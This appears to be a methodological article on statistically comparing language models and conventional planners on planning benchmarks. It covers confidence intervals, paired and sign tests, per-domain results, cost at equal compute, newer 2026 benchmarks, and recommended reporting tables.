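Suppose a server costs $20 an hour. If it handles many requests at once and generates 2,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost about $2.80. If it handles one request at a time at 50 tokens per second, a million tokens cost about $111 with the same model and hardware. A self-hosting cost is therefore hard to interpret without the number of parallel requests. A comparison between a self-hosted open model and a closed one should include the hardware, hours and tokens used, plus a commercial host's price for the open model if there is one.

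### Three comparisons on 360 planning problems

Corrêa and colleagues tested each model once on 360 planning problems, 45 from each of eight domains. The intervals below use the published totals from the May 2026 version of the paper and the unpaired formula, since the totals don't show which problems each system solved. Scorpion Maidu is the best conventional planner in the study.

| Comparison | Solved | Difference | 95% interval |
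|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu | 245 and 234 | 3.1 points | −3.8 to 9.9 |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 205 and 157 | 13.3 points | 6.1 to 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | 161 and 157 | 1.1 points | −6.1 to 8.4 |

Only the second comparison has a clear winner. The last two rows also support different conclusions about whether closed models plan better than open ones, since GPT-5 was far ahead of DeepSeek-R1 while Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with it.

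The third comparison was in effect run twice, and the models' ranking by total reversed. In the 2025 version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 155 problems, two fewer than DeepSeek-R1. In the 2026 version, it solved six more problems than before, which put it four ahead of DeepSeek-R1. The 2025 version describes the settings as the defaults, while the 2026 version gives a temperature of 0.1, so the six extra problems could come from the settings or from run noise.

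### New problems and new domains

The intervals in the table are about new problems from the same eight domains. A claim about planning in general also has to cover new domains, and the results by domain are more informative for that. These are the figures for GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and LAMA, another conventional planner:

| Domain (45 problems each) | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 21 | 19 | 28 |
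| Childsnack | 38 | 33 | 18 |
| Floortile | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 35 | 27 | 45 |
| Rovers | 14 | 9 | 34 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 10 | 21 |
| Spanner | 45 | 38 | 15 |
| Transport | 27 | 16 | 33 |
| Total | 205 | 157 | 204 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek-R1 in all eight domains, by 2 to 11 problems. If the two models were equally likely to win each domain, one of them would win all eight less than 1% of the time. A t interval from the eight differences is about 8 to 18 percentage points. Its exact width isn't reliable because it is narrower than the interval for new problems, as in the earlier example of an even gain. Still, the evidence favours GPT-5 for both targets.

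Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu each won four domains. The t interval for the difference between them is about −20 to +26 points, more than three times as wide as the interval for new problems.

The table shows how much comparisons of models with planners vary by domain. GPT-5 and LAMA almost tied overall, but GPT-5 solved 45 Spanner problems to LAMA's 15, and LAMA solved 34 Rovers problems to GPT-5's 14. The near tie depends on the mix of domains, and GPT-5 would have won easily with two more domains like Spanner.

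Even the wide interval applies to new domains only if they resemble these eight. All eight come from one track of the 2023 planning competition, and none involves uncertainty, competing agents or a goal stated in ordinary English.

### What results on each problem would add

With a list of the problems each configuration solved, a reader could run a paired test, but the domain totals already limit its possible results. For example, DeepSeek-R1 solved 19 Blocksworld problems, so it solved at most 19 there that GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 solved every Spanner problem, so the limit there is zero. Across all domains, these limits add up to 76 problems, in which case GPT-5 solved 124 that DeepSeek-R1 missed. The sign test would then give p of about 0.001, and any other split that fits the totals gives a lower value. GPT-5's lead is therefore statistically significant whatever the results on individual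 problems were.

Those results would still give a more precise estimate of the lead. The paired interval could be as wide as 13.3 ± 7.6 points, in the case just described, or as narrow as 13.3 ± 3.5 points, if GPT-5 solved everything that DeepSeek-R1 did.

The same approach leads to the opposite conclusion for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu. Their domain scores differ so much that at least 33 problems must be discordant. The most favourable split for Gemini is therefore 22 to 11, which gives p = 0.08. No set of results that fits the totals would make Gemini's 11-problem lead significant at the 5% level, so only more data could settle whether the two differ.

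Publishing the outcomes also lets others study combinations of methods. In the 2025 version, GPT-5 solved three Floortile problems that LAMA couldn't. Given this and the domain totals, running both and using VAL to pick a valid plan would solve at least 257 of the 360 problems, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved. Running LAMA first and calling GPT-5 only on the problems that LAMA fails would reduce the cost of using GPT-5.

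### Obfuscated problems

Corrêa and colleagues also tested obfuscated versions of the problems, in which random strings replace all the names. The models usually do worse on these, but Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of the obfuscated Blocksworld problems, compared with 35 of the standard ones.

A lead of four problems gives p = 0.125 at best, so it could easily be luck and doesn't show that meaningless names help. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger lead on obfuscated Blocksworld, solving 28 problems compared with 21 in the standard version. That difference could be significant if few problems were solved in only one version, but Blocksworld is one domain out of eight, and the same model dropped from 38 to 25 on Childsnack when the names were obfuscated.

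Compute is another possible explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated problems it solved than on the standard ones, so comparing the two scores mixes the effect of the names with the effect of longer reasoning. In the 2025 version, the number of problems it solved fell only from 155 to 146, but those 146 solutions would have cost a user more.

### Unequal compute

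The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem, and LAMA used a single processor core. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. GPT-5 answered every prompt within 30 minutes, so the time limits were roughly comparable even though the hardware was not.

The difference in cost is also large. GPT-5 cost $100.47 for the whole experiment, or about $0.14 for each of the 720 standard and obfuscated problems. If a processor core costs $0.04 an hour, $0.14 buys three and a half hours, enough to run seven planners for 30 minutes each. A comparison at equal cost would therefore run a collection of conventional planners on each problem and accept the first plan that VAL finds valid. A model that ties with one planner would probably lose to the collection. On some problems, however, planners exhaust 8 GiB of memory long before the time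 runs out, so the extra money should go on memory instead.

DeepSeek-R1 cost $9.13 for the same experiment, about an eleventh of what GPT-5 cost. GPT-5 clearly solves more problems in one attempt. At equal cost, either model might solve more, because DeepSeek-R1 could try again whenever VAL rejected its plan. DeepSeek-R1 failed 203 standard problems. With GPT-5's budget, it could make roughly 17 more attempts at each of them, or somewhat fewer if failed attempts cost more than average. Solving 48 of them would tie GPT-5.

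Results from single attempts aren't enough to calculate whether DeepSeek-R1 would match GPT-5 with retries. If each retry had a 2% chance of solving any given failed problem, 17 more attempts would solve about 59 of them. If DeepSeek-R1 had no chance on most of the large problems, which is also plausible, it would fall short. Such a comparison would be fair for a user who can check plans with VAL and wants the most valid plans for a fixed sum. It wouldn't show that DeepSeek-R1 has better weights, and GPT-5 could also gain from retries if the budget were larger.

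### Newer open models

Two benchmarks from 2026 were used to test DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the open model that took over the `deepseek-reasoner` name. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is quite different from the original PlanBench. An agent has to answer 327 questions about a shop's records by finding and combining the right tools from a collection of 1,665. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains 307 household tasks with hidden restrictions. For example, a model asked to remove wrinkles from a suit might propose ironing it, learn that there is no iron, and have to plan again.

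These are the published scores and the half-widths of their 95% intervals:

| Model | Weights | PlanBench-XL | AdaPlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 77.1% ± 4.6 | 34.5% ± 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | 63.1% ± 5.2 | 35.5% ± 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 51.9% ± 5.4 | not run |
| GPT-5 | Closed | not run | 67.8% ± 5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 19.0% ± 4.3 | 29.3% ± 5.1 |

There is no consistent gap between closed and open models on PlanBench-XL and AdaPlanBench. On PlanBench-XL, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 11.2 points above GPT-5.4, with an unpaired interval of about 4 to 19, and 14 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. On AdaPlanBench, it was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and far behind GPT-5. AdaPlanBench reports in its summary that open models typically score at or below 30%, but it lists DeepSeek among the proprietary models. DeepSeek (2026) had released the V4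 preview as an open model on 24 April.

PlanBench-XL measured the lead over GPT-5.4 in only one configuration, with output limited to 8,192 tokens for every model and the temperature set to 0. If the limit included hidden reasoning, it could have cut off GPT-5.4 on difficult steps. A test with a higher limit would show whether the lead comes from the models or the token limit.

On AdaPlanBench, the comparison between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on how plans are marked. Three language models rate each final plan from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and a plan passes only if it averages at least 4 on each. With a pass mark of 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have a clear lead, 68.7% to 57.0%. Liu and colleagues report that the ranking stays largely the same at other pass marks, which is true of most of the ten models but not of this pair. Some judges also come from the same companies as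 the models they mark. GPT-5.4 decides whether plans break the restrictions, and an older DeepSeek model is one of the three that rate quality. Human checks of 166 judgments about the restrictions found 90% exact agreement, but they don't rule out a small bias towards one company's models.

### How the two benchmarks report uncertainty

Both papers give an interval for every accuracy score, which makes the calculations above possible. PlanBench-XL uses the bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. With more than 300 problems, this works about as well as any other method for mid-range scores. But it gives 0% ± 0 for the two models that solved no problems, while a Wilson interval for 0 out of 327 problems is 0% to 1.2%.

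AdaPlanBench uses Wald intervals, which introduce little error there because no model scored near 0% or 100%. The lowest score, 14.4% for the open model Qwen3-8B, has a Wald interval of 10.5% to 18.3% and a Wilson interval of 10.9% to 18.8%.

The two papers also measure variation between runs differently. PlanBench-XL repeated its harder setting, in which some useful tools are missing or broken, with three random seeds for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, and scores varied by at most 3 points. The seeds changed which tools were blocked, not how the model sampled its answers. The repeats therefore show that the choice of blocked tools hardly matters, but they don't measure run noise in the main setting. AdaPlanBench averaged three runs for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which can't run at temperature 0, and relied mainly on single runs at temperature 0 for the others. The Wald formula doesn't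 account for the averaging, so the intervals for the GPT-5 models are, if anything, slightly too wide.

Both treat the problems as independent. But the PlanBench-XL questions share tools and record types, so its intervals may be too narrow to support claims about other shops. Both give intervals for single scores, not for paired differences.

Papers should also report how many problems each model solved and attempted, so that readers can tell whether the score leaves any out. GPT-5.4's 51.90% on PlanBench-XL can't come from one run of 327 problems, because 169 solved would be 51.68% and 170 would be 51.99%. It fits 164 out of 316, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 63.08% fits 205 out of 325. Some problems may have been dropped because of errors. Counting GPT-5.4's 11 missing problems as failures would lower its score to 50.2%, which doesn't affect the comparison here but could change the result of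 a closer one.

### A filled-in reporting table

The comparison between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 can fill most of a reporting table:

| Item | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Closed | Open |
| Name sent to the service | `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | `deepseek-reasoner` |
| Provider | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
| Temperature | 1.0 (the only option) | 0.1 |
| Output limit | Provider's default | Provider's default |
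| Tools and feedback | None | None |
| Attempts per problem | 1 | 1 |
| Problems | 360, in eight domains | The same 360 |
| Solved (95% Wilson interval) | 205, 57% (52 to 62) | 157, 44% (39 to 49) |
| Average cost per problem, including obfuscated ones | $0.14 | $0.013 |
| Difference on new problems | 13.3 points (6 to 21, unpaired) | |
| Difference on new domains | 13.3 points (8 to 18, from eight domains) | |
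| Domains won | 8 | 0 |

Researchers running a new experiment should also report the dates of the first and last calls, the number of input, output and thinking tokens, the number of failed calls and the discordant counts. For an open model, they should add the exact release of the weights, their numerical precision, the serving software and, if they ran the model locally, the hardware and hours used. They can enter "not disclosed" in the table for anything the provider won't disclose.

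The sentence that goes with the table should name the configurations and the population, and claim no more than the interval allows. For a clear result:

With one attempt per problem, GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 planning problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 157. The difference is 13 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 21 for new problems from the same domains). GPT-5 solved more problems in all eight domains.

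For an undecided result:

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234, a difference of 3 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 10). Each led in four domains, and the data don't show which would solve more problems in a new set.

For a result that depends on cost:

"GPT-5 solved 48 more problems than DeepSeek-R1 with one attempt each, at about 11 times the cost per problem. We did not test DeepSeek-R1 with repeated attempts on the same budget, so we can't say which model solves more problems per dollar when VAL checks the plans."
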